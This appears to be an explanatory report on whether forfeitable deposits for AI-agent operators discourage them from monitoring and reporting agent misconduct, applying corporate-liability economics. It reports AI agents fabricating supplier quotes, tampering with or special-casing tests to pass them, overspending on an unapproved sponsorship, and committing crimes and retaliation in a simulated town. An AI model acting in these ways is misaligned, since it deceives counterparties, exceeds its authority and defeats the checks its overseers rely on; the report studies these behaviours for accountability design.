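# How operator liability can discourage detecting and reporting misconduct by AI agents

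## Operators, agents and forfeitable stakes

AI agents now buy goods, write code and answer customers for the companies that run them, and some of them lie, overspend or delete things. One proposed remedy is to have the company running an agent deposit money and lose part of it whenever somebody establishes that the agent misbehaved. The deposit gives the company a reason to prevent misconduct, but it may also discourage the company from looking for it, since its own findings could be used to take the deposit. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen described this conflict in 1994 in firms that are liable for their employees' crimes, and economists of law have studied it since.

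For example, a wholesaler might run a purchasing agent on an online marketplace. The wholesaler has deposited €50,000 with the marketplace and loses €20,000 of it for each proven deception. While negotiating an order of cardboard boxes, the agent falsely tells a supplier that a competitor has offered a lower price. The supplier believes the message, cuts its price and earns €8,000 less on the order. The supplier has only the message as evidence, and it looks like ordinary bargaining. The wholesaler's logs contain every quote the agent has received, and a short search of them would show that the competitor's offer never existed.

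The wholesaler is invented, but an AI model has behaved this way in a test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5 and two rival models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Opus 5 fabricated competitor quotes when negotiating with suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs could check the quotes because it ran the simulation, but a real supplier usually has no way to do so.

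If the wholesaler pays someone to read the logs, they might find the fault early and prevent the next ten lies. But they would also create a record of a lie that nobody knew about, which would cost the wholesaler €20,000. The question is whether the deposit makes the wholesaler more or less likely to check the logs, and what arrangement would make checking them worthwhile for the wholesaler.

### Who can take the money, and on what evidence

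The wholesaler is the *operator*, the person or company that runs an AI agent and is responsible for what it does. A developer that runs its own model is also an operator. This report follows *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) in using *agent* to mean an AI system that takes instructions in ordinary language, forms a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight. Lawyers use the word more widely, for anyone who acts on another's behalf, and call the other party the *principal*. *Misconduct* is conduct that breaks a rule backed by the deposit, regardless of the AI's intent, and each instance of it is one *wrong*. The deposit is the *stake*, and the amount taken from it for one established wrong is the *forfeit*, which corresponds to a fine in the literature on companies.

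Rules for agents have to be written down before they can be enforced. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts or platform terms specify acceptable agent behaviour and name the arbitrators and standards of evidence for disputes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) separates objective rules, which a program can check against a record, from subjective ones, which need interpretation. Replacing the subjective rule "Do not deceive suppliers" with the objective rule "Cite a competing price only if the log contains that quote" would make enforcement far easier, but would cover only one kind of lie.

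The counterparty, the platform, an arbitrator or a regulator can start a forfeit, and each has different evidence. The supplier has the messages it received. The marketplace has the agent's messages to every supplier, and might notice that the agent mentions a cheaper rival in each negotiation. An arbitrator sees what the parties hand over. A regulator may have the power to demand the wholesaler's logs but no particular reason to do so. All of them would probably need those logs to prove this lie. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, makes the log of the interaction the primary evidence in lawsuits over harm by agents. Hua and colleagues list as one defect of present arrangements that a claimant may have to obtain evidence from the party facing the claim.

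### Strict liability, paid in advance

The law has two basic ways to hold a principal liable for an agent's wrongs, which *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares. Under *strict vicarious liability*, the principal pays however carefully it supervised the agent. Under *duty-based liability*, it pays only if it failed to do something the law required, such as monitoring or reporting. A wholesaler that had tested its agent for months would still pay for the false quote under the strict rule. If the law instead required it to review the agent's logs weekly, it would pay only if it had skipped the review.

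Existing law limits operators' ability to avoid liability by blaming an AI agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that a principal may be liable even when the agent departs from its instructions. California's AB 316, which Yao discusses, bars defendants from pleading an AI system's autonomy as a standalone defence, though it does not by itself create strict liability. Yao also recounts a *New York Times* report about a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not afford that and ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

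A stake that the operator loses on proof of misconduct is a form of strict liability, because only the agent's conduct has to be proved. Careful and careless operators lose the same amount. Unlike under an ordinary strict liability rule, the operator pays in advance, so nobody has to recover the money from a bankrupt company, and the loss is limited to the stake. After two proven lies the wholesaler has €10,000 left; a third takes that, and a fourth costs nothing unless the marketplace demands a top-up. Courts may still hold the operator liable for more, depending on the contract and the law. The arrangement resembles the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave a slave to trade with, which limited the owner's liability to the value of the fund. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a digital version for AI agents.

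From here on, *S* is the stake, *F* is the forfeit, *n* is the number of wrongs, *h* is the harm each wrong does, and *p* is the chance that a wrong is sanctioned. *M* is the operator's cost of monitoring, and *g* is the chance that outsiders find a wrong the operator already knows of.

With an untouched stake, one wrong costs the operator *pF* on average. Arlen and Kraakman want that expected cost to equal the harm, so that *pF = h*, which gives

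*F = h / p*.

Suppose one such lie in ten leads to a forfeit. The wholesaler then expects to lose 0.1 × €20,000 = €2,000 for a lie that costs the supplier €8,000. A forfeit that matched the expected loss to the harm would be €80,000, but the whole stake is only €50,000, and taking all of it would raise the expected loss only to €5,000. A stake can make the operator bear the full harm of a single wrong only if *S* is at least *h / p*, so wrongs that are hard to detect require very large deposits. The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, although the operator can change it by how it reads its own logs.

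### Why the operator should pay at all

The standard case for holding principals liable, as Kraakman sets it out in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), begins with agents who cannot pay. An employee who causes a million euros of damage but owns only ten thousand has too little to lose, and without vicarious liability the employer has little reason to urge more care. An AI agent ordinarily owns nothing. One could design agents to value money of their own, but *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that this could create dangerous conflicts of interest between agents and the people they serve.

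Another reason to hold principals liable is that they can often supervise their agents more cheaply and accurately than a court can. The wholesaler writes its agent's instructions, sets its spending limits and holds its logs. Liability also makes the wholesaler pay for the harm its agent does, so it will use the agent less wherever the agent does more damage than good. This effect on use does not depend on the principal having any control over the agent. The argument from supervision does require control, and Kraakman notes that liability for principals who cannot monitor is unlikely to reduce accidents.

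*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 forum post, applies the same reasoning to AI. It proposes making deployers as liable for a model's actions as for their own, because the party best placed to prevent harm will then invest in reducing it. One commenter added that a negligence rule could discourage companies from producing evidence of their models' risks, since it might later be used to prove them negligent. Arlen makes the opposite objection, that strict liability can discourage a firm from looking for misconduct. Both worries are reasonable, and which matters more depends on what the operator must do to avoid paying.

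### Prevention, policing and three ways to fail

Arlen and Kraakman classify a principal's measures against misconduct by their effect on *p*, the probability that misconduct is detected and sanctioned. *Preventive measures* make misconduct harder or less rewarding without changing *p*. Their examples include tighter security at a drug warehouse and pay that does not reward short-run profit. *Policing measures*, which are monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise *p*. For example, a securities firm polices its brokers by recording their calls.

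For the wholesaler, removing the agent's freedom to mention competing offers would be prevention, and having a second model compare sent messages with the quotes on file would be policing. Many real controls do both. A filter that blocks unsupported price claims before they go out prevents lies, but if it also keeps a list of what it blocked, the list could help a claimant show that the agent had a habit of lying. Arlen and Kraakman treat such a measure as partly policing. The distinction matters because strict liability handles prevention well but runs into problems with policing. An operator facing the right expected forfeit can choose the cheapest preventive safeguards itself, without a court needing to know which ones those are.

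An operator can fall short on policing in three separate ways.

- **Not looking.** The logs exist and nobody reads them. The wholesaler doesn't know about the false quote, but an arbitrator who obtained the logs next year could still find it.
- **Not recording.** The wholesaler switches off logging or deletes the logs after a day. Now neither it nor anyone else can reconstruct what the agent knew when it wrote to the supplier.
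- **Not reporting.** The wholesaler has read the logs, knows about the lie and keeps quiet. Here *g* becomes important, because silence pays only if outsiders are unlikely to discover the wrong by themselves.

Solving one of these problems can leave the others in place. A rule that forces the wholesaler to keep logs for five years doesn't make it read them, and a generous reward for confessing has little effect on an operator that has deliberately avoided finding any misconduct.

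### Stakes that researchers have proposed for AI agents

The closest match to the wholesaler's deposit is the "verifiable agent insurance" of Hua and colleagues, who built a working version on a public blockchain. The operator registers a promise, such as emailing only the addresses on a list, and locks up a reserve to back it. While the agent works, software records its tool calls in a log. The operator keeps the log, but the software sends the user a signed fingerprint of it after every entry, so later tampering can be detected. A user who suspects a violation files a challenge and posts a bond, which goes to the operator if the challenge fails. The operator then has three days to send the log to an independent verifier. The user is paid from the reserve if a violation is proven, or if the log does not arrive or does not match its fingerprints, so the operator cannot avoid paying by losing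 the log.

Across three sets of test tasks, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and wrongly flagged 6.7% of clean runs. Successful attacks in one benchmark, where the detection rate exceeded 90%, raised the average considerably. In simulated customer service, which is closer to the purchasing agent's work, the system caught violations in only 16% to 19% of the runs that contained them. That rose to around 60% after the researchers changed the software to log information such as a customer's consent as structured data instead of unstructured conversation.

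*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes that the operator or a guarantor post a bond to cover accidents such as an agent deleting too much of a database. After a failure, a recovery tool restores what it can, and the bond pays for the remaining loss up to a cap set in advance by the contract. A receipt signed by the infrastructure provider allows automatic payment unless someone disputes the claim in time. Evidence signed only by the operator's own software goes to arbitration. In simulated database failures, the scheme cut uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local recovery alone, but an ordinary escrow account with the same payout rule did equally well. The scheme does not cover leaks, irreversible transfers or damage to reputation. It would also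 be a poor fit for a case where an agent lies to a supplier to get a lower price, because there would be no snapshot to restore and no third party's receipt as evidence of the lie.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents post a bond before high-consequence tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer verifies malicious or negligent action. Forfeiture depends on the agent's conduct, so even a careful operator would lose the bond if the agent was negligent. Under the payment standard in *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an underwriter insures the user against specified failures and may require collateral from the agent's provider. If a covered failure occurs, the provider forfeits the collateral, which offsets the underwriter's payout. An evaluator or arbiter settles disputes. In conventional insurance, by contrast, most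 of the money at risk belongs to the insurer. Trout and colleagues report that most AI-agent risk currently falls, unpriced, under cyber and liability policies written for other purposes.

The designs also differ in where the forfeited money goes. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose destroying the deployer's bond after a verified finding of harm and, in return, capping the deployer's exposure while its agent stays within authorized limits. Moonbeam, a blockchain company, argues in its position piece *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) that the money should go to the victim. The choice affects detection as well as fairness, because a supplier who could collect €20,000 has a reason to investigate a suspicious quote that it would not have if the money were destroyed.

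Even then, the supplier must suspect misconduct. Under verifiable agent insurance, the supplier would also have to be a registered claimant for that session, and the wholesaler's promise would have to cover invented quotes. The three-day deadline for producing the log starts only when somebody files a challenge, and a supplier who mistakes the false quote for ordinary haggling won't file one.

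## How strict liability can discourage a firm from looking

If the supplier never suspects the false quote, the lie will probably come out only if the wholesaler finds it in its own logs. Companies had the same problem with employees long before AI agents existed. A brokerage that tapes its brokers' calls may be the only party able to catch a broker misleading a customer, but under strict vicarious liability it must pay for the lie once the authorities can prove it. Arlen showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that such a firm may save money by not taping the calls, and that a larger fine can make taping even less attractive. Three years later, Arlen and Kraakman restated the argument with a short numerical example. They also described a separate problem, that employees may not believe the firm is really listening.

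### What the argument assumes

Monitoring deters employees only if they care about being caught. Arlen and Kraakman focus mainly on deliberate wrongs such as fraud, which wrongdoers usually hide. Taping brokers' calls, for example, deters them from lying to customers because a broker who expects someone to hear the tape also expects punishment. Taping doesn't make lying any harder, so if brokers were indifferent to punishment, the tapes would expose lies without deterring any.

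Strict liability discourages monitoring only if monitoring also leaves some wrongs undeterred. A firm with thousands of employees cannot deter all of them, and it is liable for whatever the rest do. If taping stopped every lie, the tapes would expose none, and strict liability would give the firm a strong reason to tape.

This problem arises only if what the firm learns might reach the authorities, which can happen without the firm's help. Prosecutors who suspect a crime can subpoena company records, and in the United States neither a firm nor its managers can withhold those records by claiming the right against self-incrimination. In the case of the securities firm Princeton Newport, the government inferred from the firm's trading records that an employee might have traded illegally. It later found evidence against the firm itself in the firm's documents and its tapes of traders' calls.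 People inside the firm may also report what they know. Arlen and Kraakman mention a California statute that makes managers personally liable for failing to report certain violations, and federal laws that provide bounties for informants. Any risk that the authorities will get the information creates the problem, and a greater risk makes it worse.

The last assumption is that the fine stays the same however the firm behaved, even if the firm's own monitoring made the wrong easier to prove. The wholesaler's €20,000 forfeit works this way, because the amount is the same whether a supplier or the wholesaler's own log review exposed the lie.

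These conditions don't always hold. When a factory has plainly caused a chemical spill, the firm will pay whether or not it finds out which employee opened the valve, so an internal investigation adds nothing to its expected fine. Arlen and Kraakman also accept that ordinary strict liability is good enough where the government can easily detect misconduct on its own, or where preventive measures and internal discipline can stop it completely.

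### When no fine is large enough

Let *n₀* be the number of wrongs without monitoring and *p₀* the chance that each one leads to a fine. With monitoring, these become *n₁* and *p₁*. A firm that doesn't monitor expects to pay *n₀p₀F*. A firm that does monitor expects to pay *n₁p₁F* and also spends *M* on the monitoring. It will therefore monitor only if

*n₁p₁F + M < n₀p₀F*.

Monitoring pushes expected fines in both directions. The firm has fewer wrongs to pay for, which Arlen and Kraakman call the *deterrent effect*. But each remaining wrong is more likely to lead to a fine, which they call the *liability enhancement effect*. One can split the saving in expected fines accordingly:

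*n₀p₀F − n₁p₁F = (n₀ − n₁)p₀F − n₁(p₁ − p₀)F*.

The deterrent effect is *(n₀ − n₁)p₀F*, the amount that the prevented wrongs would have cost the firm. The liability enhancement effect is *n₁(p₁ − p₀)F*, the extra cost of the wrongs that monitoring failed to prevent. If the liability enhancement effect exceeds the deterrent effect, the firm loses money by monitoring even when monitoring is free.

In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees commit a wrong if the firm doesn't monitor, and the authorities detect one wrong in five. If the firm monitors, only three employees commit a wrong, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F*, or *F*, without monitoring, and 3 × 1/2 × *F* + *M*, or 1.5*F* + *M*, with it. Having fewer wrongs saves the firm 0.4*F*, but the higher chance of detection adds 0.9*F*, before counting the cost of monitoring, *M*.

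A larger fine doesn't help, because it multiplies the firm's expected fines by the same factor whether or not it monitors. At €20,000 per wrong, the firm expects to pay €20,000 if it doesn't monitor and €30,000 plus the cost of monitoring if it does. At €200,000 per wrong, the expected fines are €200,000 and €300,000, so monitoring adds €100,000 instead of €10,000. Monitoring would also prevent two wrongs. If each does €8,000 of harm, the firm would turn down a €1,000 monitoring programme that would prevent €16,000 of harm.

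In the example, monitoring makes detection 2.5 times as likely, so it lowers expected fines only if it cuts the number of wrongs by more than that factor, from five to fewer than two. The more monitoring raises the chance of detection, the more wrongs it has to deter to lower expected fines. Preventive measures don't expose the wrongs that remain, so every wrong they prevent saves the firm money.

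The example understates the firm's reason not to look, because it assumes that the firm gains nothing from the wrongs. If each wrong earns the firm an amount *B*, deterring two of them costs it a further 2*B*. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models firms that profit from misconduct in every period until someone detects it. Detection brings a fine and ends the income. In one of the paper's numerical cases, with a low fine, the firm can get a 40% discount on the fine by raising its chance of detection from 40% to 60% per period. The firm declines because, even with the discount, its expected gain from misconduct would fall from 1.40 to 1.16 in the model's units, as the misconduct would last 1.7 periods on average instead of 2.5.

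### When a large enough fine exists but distorts other decisions

Monitoring may deter enough wrongs to outweigh the higher chance that each one is detected. In a milder version of the example, Arlen and Kraakman suppose that monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to two and raises the chance of detection only from 1/5 to 1/3. Expected fines then fall from *F* to two-thirds of *F*, so the firm gains from monitoring whenever *M* is less than a third of *F*. A large enough fine will therefore persuade the firm to monitor.

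That fine is too large for other purposes. The usual formula, *F = h / p*, gives a fine of 3*h* when the firm monitors and *p* is 1/3. If each wrong causes €8,000 of harm, the fine is €24,000. Monitoring prevents three wrongs, or €24,000 of harm, but saves the firm only a third of one fine, or €8,000. If monitoring costs €15,000, the firm won't do it, even though the harm prevented exceeds the cost.

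For the firm to be willing to spend up to the full €24,000, the fine would have to be €72,000, which is three times the usual amount and more than the wholesaler's whole deposit. Each remaining wrong would then cost the firm €24,000 on average while doing only €8,000 of harm. The firm would be willing to spend €20,000 on a safeguard that prevents one such wrong, wasting €12,000. It would also sell less than it should, because its prices would have to cover more than the harm its misconduct does. A fixed fine can encourage the right amount of monitoring or the right amount of prevention and output, but not all three.

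The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose the firm already monitors, with *n* wrongs and a chance of detection *p*. One extra euro of monitoring would prevent a small number of wrongs, *a*, and raise the chance of detection by a small amount, *b*. The extra euro prevents harm worth *ah*, so monitoring has reached the right level when *ah* = 1. The firm saves *(ap − nb)F* in expected fines and will stop at that level only if this saving also equals 1. Setting the two amounts equal gives

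*F = h / (p − nb/a)*.

If monitoring had no effect on detection, *b* would be zero and the formula would reduce to *h / p*. For any positive *b* the fine has to be higher, and once *nb/a* is as large as *p*, as in the five-wrongs example, no fine will work. To calculate the fine, a court would need to know how strongly employees respond to monitoring and how much the monitoring reveals. This undercuts the usual advantage of strict liability, which is that a court needs little information to apply it.

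### Why employees may not believe the threat

So far we have assumed that employees know how closely the firm monitors them. In practice, a broker often can't tell whether a call is being recorded or whether anyone will ever listen to the recording. Monitoring that employees can't see deters them only if they believe it is happening, and they have good reason to be sceptical.

Suppose the brokerage announces that it will monitor and everyone believes it, so only three brokers commit a wrong. If the firm does monitor, its expected cost is 1.5*F* + *M*, as before. If it secretly doesn't, each wrong has the original one-in-five chance of being detected, and the firm's expected cost is only 0.6*F*. It therefore saves 0.9*F* + *M* by not monitoring. The brokers can work this out, so they don't believe the announcement, and five of them commit a wrong. Arlen and Kraakman call this the *credibility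 problem*.

The same problem would arise even in the milder example, where visible monitoring can save the firm money. With two wrongs, real monitoring costs the firm two-thirds of *F* plus *M*, while pretending to monitor costs it two-fifths of *F*. A fine that makes monitoring worthwhile when employees can see it may therefore produce no monitoring at all when they can't. Promising occasional random checks doesn't help, because the firm has the same reason to skip each check when it comes due.

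The problem is worst for reporting, because a firm can report a wrong only after it has happened, when it is too late to deter it. If outsiders would discover the wrong with probability *g*, a firm that stays silent pays *gF* on average, where *F* is the fine. If reporting leads to a certain fine, a firm that reports pays *F*. With a €20,000 fine and a one-in-five chance of discovery, reporting would cost the firm €16,000 more on average than staying silent. The firm might gain something by deterring other employees, but only if they notice the report and expect the firm to report them too.

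A firm sometimes has a reason to monitor besides making its threats credible. Catching a dishonest broker prevents that broker's next fraud, and ending an ongoing wrong early can reduce the harm the firm must pay for. Arlen and Kraakman accept that these benefits may make a threat to monitor credible, depending on how much future liability the firm avoids and what the monitoring costs. The firm may still monitor too little, because when it decides how closely to monitor, it ignores the employees whom closer monitoring would have deterred. The credibility problem also disappears if employees can inspect the monitoring in advance and the firm cannot scale it back once they have adjusted their behaviour.

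Reputation can help in other cases. A firm that will employ people for many years may keep its word so that employees continue to believe it. This works only if employees learn fairly quickly whether the firm did what it promised, and if the firm has much to lose from breaking a promise. Ordinary employees rarely learn enough. A broker who hears of no punishments can't tell whether nobody lied, the firm never listened, or it listened and kept quiet. Senior officers usually know what the firm monitors and what it has found, so a reputation for policing them is more plausible. The firm must also expect to survive. A firm close to failure gains little from a good reputation. If everyone knows when the relationship will end, the firm has no reason to monitor in the final period. Employees who foresee this will also doubt that it will monitor in the period before, and by the same reasoning in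 every earlier one.

A firm could instead hire an outsider to monitor, investigate and report. This solves the problem if the outsider has its own reasons to do the job even when the firm would rather it didn't. A contract that pays the outsider for each report may not be enough, because the firm can secretly offer it a better deal to look less carefully or keep quiet. The outsider's concern for its reputation might prevent such a deal, as might an arrangement that stops the two from communicating. Outsiders also tend to know less than insiders. To detect price-fixing, for example, they would need regular reports on production costs, pricing and negotiations, which few firms like to share. And hiring an outsider doesn't make the firm report what its own staff discover.

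### Whether fines are too high or too low

Many economists of law have been content with strict liability. Fischel and Sykes (1996), in *Corporate Crime*, argue that a legal system with appropriate civil remedies doesn't need corporate criminal liability, and that criminal liability in practice deters firms too much. Arlen and Kraakman class them as advocates of strict liability for corporations. Arlen and Kraakman also prefer strict liability for most decisions about prevention and for the level of output, and object to it only for policing. The complaint about excessive deterrence supports Arlen and Kraakman on one point, because it counts against raising the fine until the firm monitors, which in the milder example would mean a fine of 9*h* where the usual formula gives 3*h*.

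Arlen (2012), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, later argued that for most important crimes, the best form of corporate liability differs from both the classic models of vicarious liability and the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of punishing individuals. Becker's model is the source of the idea of dividing harm by the chance of detection.

In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) considers the claim that harsh penalties reduce monitoring, but he complains that actual penalties are seldom harsh. Fines on public corporations between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of their market value. The French bank BNP Paribas paid a record $8.9 billion for breaking US sanctions rules, but that was only 27 to 30 cents for each dollar it had allegedly gained. Standard Chartered earned about $7 billion from hidden transactions with Iranian clients and paid $674 million. When the Federal Trade Commission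 fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, the company's share price rose by 1.8% that day.

These figures are good evidence that misconduct can be profitable. They are weaker evidence against Arlen's argument, which doesn't require large fines. In the five-wrongs example, monitoring loses money whatever the size of the fine, and it loses more when the wrongs are profitable, as they were for the banks. If *n₁p₁* is smaller than *n₀p₀*, higher fines would lead to more monitoring, and Coffee is right that tougher penalties would help. Otherwise, higher fines would make firms even less willing to look. We can't determine which is the case from data on the size of fines and on share prices.

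Coffee also cites more direct evidence. The business scholar Eugene Soltes studied the internal records of several large multinationals and found at least two recorded instances of misconduct per firm per week. So these firms did look, which the most pessimistic version of Arlen's argument would not predict. But Coffee says this may be about ten times what public enforcement data show. Of more than 3,000 corporations sentenced under the US federal guidelines, only five ever received the credit for reporting themselves, although the legal scholar Brandon Garrett estimates that about 3% of corporate defendants did report themselves in 2012. Firms that regularly find misconduct but seldom report it behave much as the credibility problem predicts. This evidence is not a clean test, because the guidelines also reduce fines for firms with compliance programmes, by as much as 95% on some estimates.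 These firms therefore did not face a fixed fine, and some may have looked mainly to earn the reduction.

Coffee also explains why managers might prefer ignorance even when the firm would not. Suppose a junior manager abroad pays bribes to win contracts. Senior managers who never authorized the bribes face little risk of prosecution, and the extra sales may raise their bonuses. Coffee would limit senior managers' incentive pay while a convicted company is on probation, to give them a personal reason to watch their subordinates. Admati and colleagues are doubtful about penalties on managers generally, because shareholders who profit from misconduct can raise managers' pay or cover their fines. Shareholders would at least find it harder to offset a court order that restricts the pay itself.

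Coffee diagnoses the problem differently from Arlen and Kraakman, but none of them would keep the fine fixed. Coffee would give little or no credit for a compliance plan that failed, but would consider immunity from prosecution for a company that turns itself in and identifies the people responsible.

### Penalties that a firm cannot survive

Fines large enough to cancel the gains from misconduct can bankrupt a firm. Coffee calculates that if the authorities catch a quarter of such schemes, they would have to fine Standard Chartered $28 billion to cancel a $7 billion gain, which would almost certainly bankrupt the bank. Hamdani and Klement (2008), in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, argue that the threat of bankruptcy can discourage a firm from monitoring.

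A well-known example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 85,000 employees in 85 countries. In 2002, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice for destroying documents related to the energy company Enron. The conviction put the firm out of business, and 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. No firm of that size can be sure of stopping every employee from breaking the law. If a single offence may destroy the firm, it gains little by reducing the number of offences from ten to five.

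Hamdani and Klement illustrate this with a firm that has assets of 100 and two employees. Without monitoring, both employees will commit fraud, and the government detects every fraud. Moderate monitoring gives the firm a 20% chance of preventing each fraud, and extensive monitoring a 50% chance. The table shows the firm's expected loss under three rules.

| Rule | No monitoring | Moderate | Extensive | Saved by moving from moderate to extensive |
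|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fraud destroys the firm | 100 | 96 | 75 | 21 |
| A fine of 50 for each fraud | 100 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Only two frauds destroy the firm | 100 | 64 | 25 | 39 |

If extensive monitoring costs 25 more than moderate monitoring, the firm will pay for it under a fine of 50 per fraud, but not if a single fraud would destroy it. The harsher rule produces less monitoring because once one employee has committed fraud, the firm gains nothing by stopping the other. Under the fine, each prevented fraud saves the firm 50. The rule that destroys the firm only if both employees commit fraud gives it an even stronger reason to monitor in this example, because preventing one fraud is enough to save the firm.

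The liability enhancement effect plays no part in this result, because the government detects every fraud in the example and monitoring can't make detection more likely. The two problems also tend to arise in different circumstances. Arlen's is most serious when outsiders detect few wrongs and the firm's own findings would make a large difference. According to Hamdani and Klement, the threat of closure is most likely to fail when the government detects most offences, because then even a diligent firm expects a conviction. It also tends to fail when monitoring technology is poor, when employees gain a lot from misconduct, and when the firm is large and decentralized. But a small firm that can realistically prevent every offence may respond to it very well.

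A partner who owns part of the firm can reason in the same way. Hamdani and Klement imagine a law firm worth 160 with two equal partners, either of whom could gain 30 by writing an illegal tax opinion. Each illegal opinion has a 90% chance of leading to a conviction that destroys the firm. If one partner is honest, the other expects to lose 72 by writing an illegal opinion and will refrain. But if one partner has already written one, the firm will probably collapse anyway, and a second opinion adds only 7.2 to the other partner's expected loss, far less than the gain of 30. A fine of 80 per offence would work better, because each partner's share of the expected fine is 36, which is more than the gain, whatever the other partner does.

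Hamdani and Klement conclude that lawmakers should generally limit penalties to fines that the firm can survive. Coffee would instead keep the firm in business by collecting large fines in shares rather than cash. A company worth $20 billion might have to issue new shares amounting to 20% of its stock to a fund for victims. The shareholders would lose about $4 billion, but the company would keep its cash and could still pay its employees and creditors. This would allow much larger penalties without closing the firm, but it would not reduce the liability enhancement effect, since a company that expects to pay in shares has as much reason to avoid creating evidence as one that expects to pay in cash.

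A deposit can reproduce the law firm's problem on a small scale. If the marketplace took the wholesaler's entire €50,000 deposit for the first proven lie, a wholesaler that expected at least one lie to be discovered would gain little by preventing the others. Taking €20,000 for each proven lie preserves the incentive to prevent more lies until the deposit runs out.

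## Whether the argument applies to operators of AI agents

The case against strict liability rests on four assumptions about firms: employees care about being caught, some of them commit wrongs anyway, what the firm learns may reach the authorities, and the fine is the same however the firm behaved. The fixed fine is the easiest to reproduce for AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls strict liability for companies that deploy agents an open legal question, but a marketplace can write a fixed forfeit into its contracts without waiting for the courts. Whether the other three assumptions hold depends on how AI agents behave and what records they leave.

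### Whether agents respond to being watched

A brokerage tapes calls to deter its brokers from lying. An AI purchasing agent might not react in the same way to an instruction saying that the wholesaler reviews its messages. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested a similar warning on five AI models, using 20 small programming tasks. Each task came with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. An agent could pass them all only by tampering with the tests or by adding a special case to its code for the contradictory one.

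In half of the 600 runs, the instructions added that a human auditor would review every change to the files. This warning had no statistically significant effect on cheating after the usual correction for testing several hypotheses at once. Two Claude models never cheated, while the GPT, Qwen and DeepSeek models cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of their runs. Ozer and Nti had more success with a much simpler measure, adding a sentence giving the specification priority over the tests. None of seven models cheated in 280 further runs with that sentence.

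Strict liability encourages preventive measures such as adding that sentence. But an operator usually has to discover a fault before it knows which sentence to add. Prevention that takes almost no effort may therefore depend on reading logs, which the forfeit discourages.

In a later experiment, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, 2026) gave similar tasks to 420 teams of three agents. The agents shared a chat but were instructed not to discuss their tasks in it. Telling a team that a human auditor reviewed the chat raised the share of agents that discussed their tasks anyway from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of these messages pointed out the faulty test, and 12 of the 68 addressed the team lead, so some agents may have seen the auditor as someone who could help.

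Monitored teams cheated slightly less. For example, when a teammate had admitted to cheating, 62.4% of monitored agents cheated, compared with 70.0% of unmonitored agents. This is weak evidence of deterrence because the comparison was exploratory and the warning concerned the chat, not the code. Cheating depended far more on the model, since the Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, whether or not they expected an auditor.

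Punishment may not deter agents, even if they take it more seriously than a warning. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, ran a simulated town whose inhabitants, all Grok models, could steal, punch one another and set fire to buildings. In some runs, agents could report a crime and the offender received a sanction. In one of the studies, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. A single agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them. When software blocked criminal actions before they took effect, there were no crimes.

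The town is an extreme case. It used only one kind of model, the main offender's instructions had encouraged its offending, and the researchers had helped design the software they were testing. Among the other agents, making crimes easier to prove went with less crime in four of five pairs of runs, which hints at deterrence. But a different kind of experiment supports the same conclusion as the town's sanctions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people with AI agents in a game in which players choose how many tokens to contribute. Allowing players to punish one another raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

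The main evidence on the other side comes from *Law in Silico* (2025), which simulates crime in several countries. Simulated crime fell steadily as the agents learned to expect heavier punishment, and in three scenarios it stopped once they expected serious consequences. But the agents were playing human citizens, so the result may reflect what the models know about people rather than how they behave when doing their own jobs.

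If an agent ignores monitoring, monitoring doesn't deter it. In Arlen and Kraakman's five-wrongs example, monitoring indifferent agents would prevent none of the wrongs but make each easier to detect, so the firm's expected fines would rise from *F* to 2.5*F*. The credibility problem also matters less, because the wholesaler gains nothing by convincing an indifferent agent. Both parts of the original argument still apply to the wholesaler's human staff, because an employee who writes instructions encouraging the agent to bluff about prices can fear dismissal as much as any broker.

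### One fault in every copy

However, preventing further misconduct is also a reason to look for it, and a stronger one for operators than for employers. An employer that catches a dishonest broker stops only that broker, while an operator that finds a fault in its agent can correct or withdraw every copy. For AI agents, this could be most of the benefit of looking.

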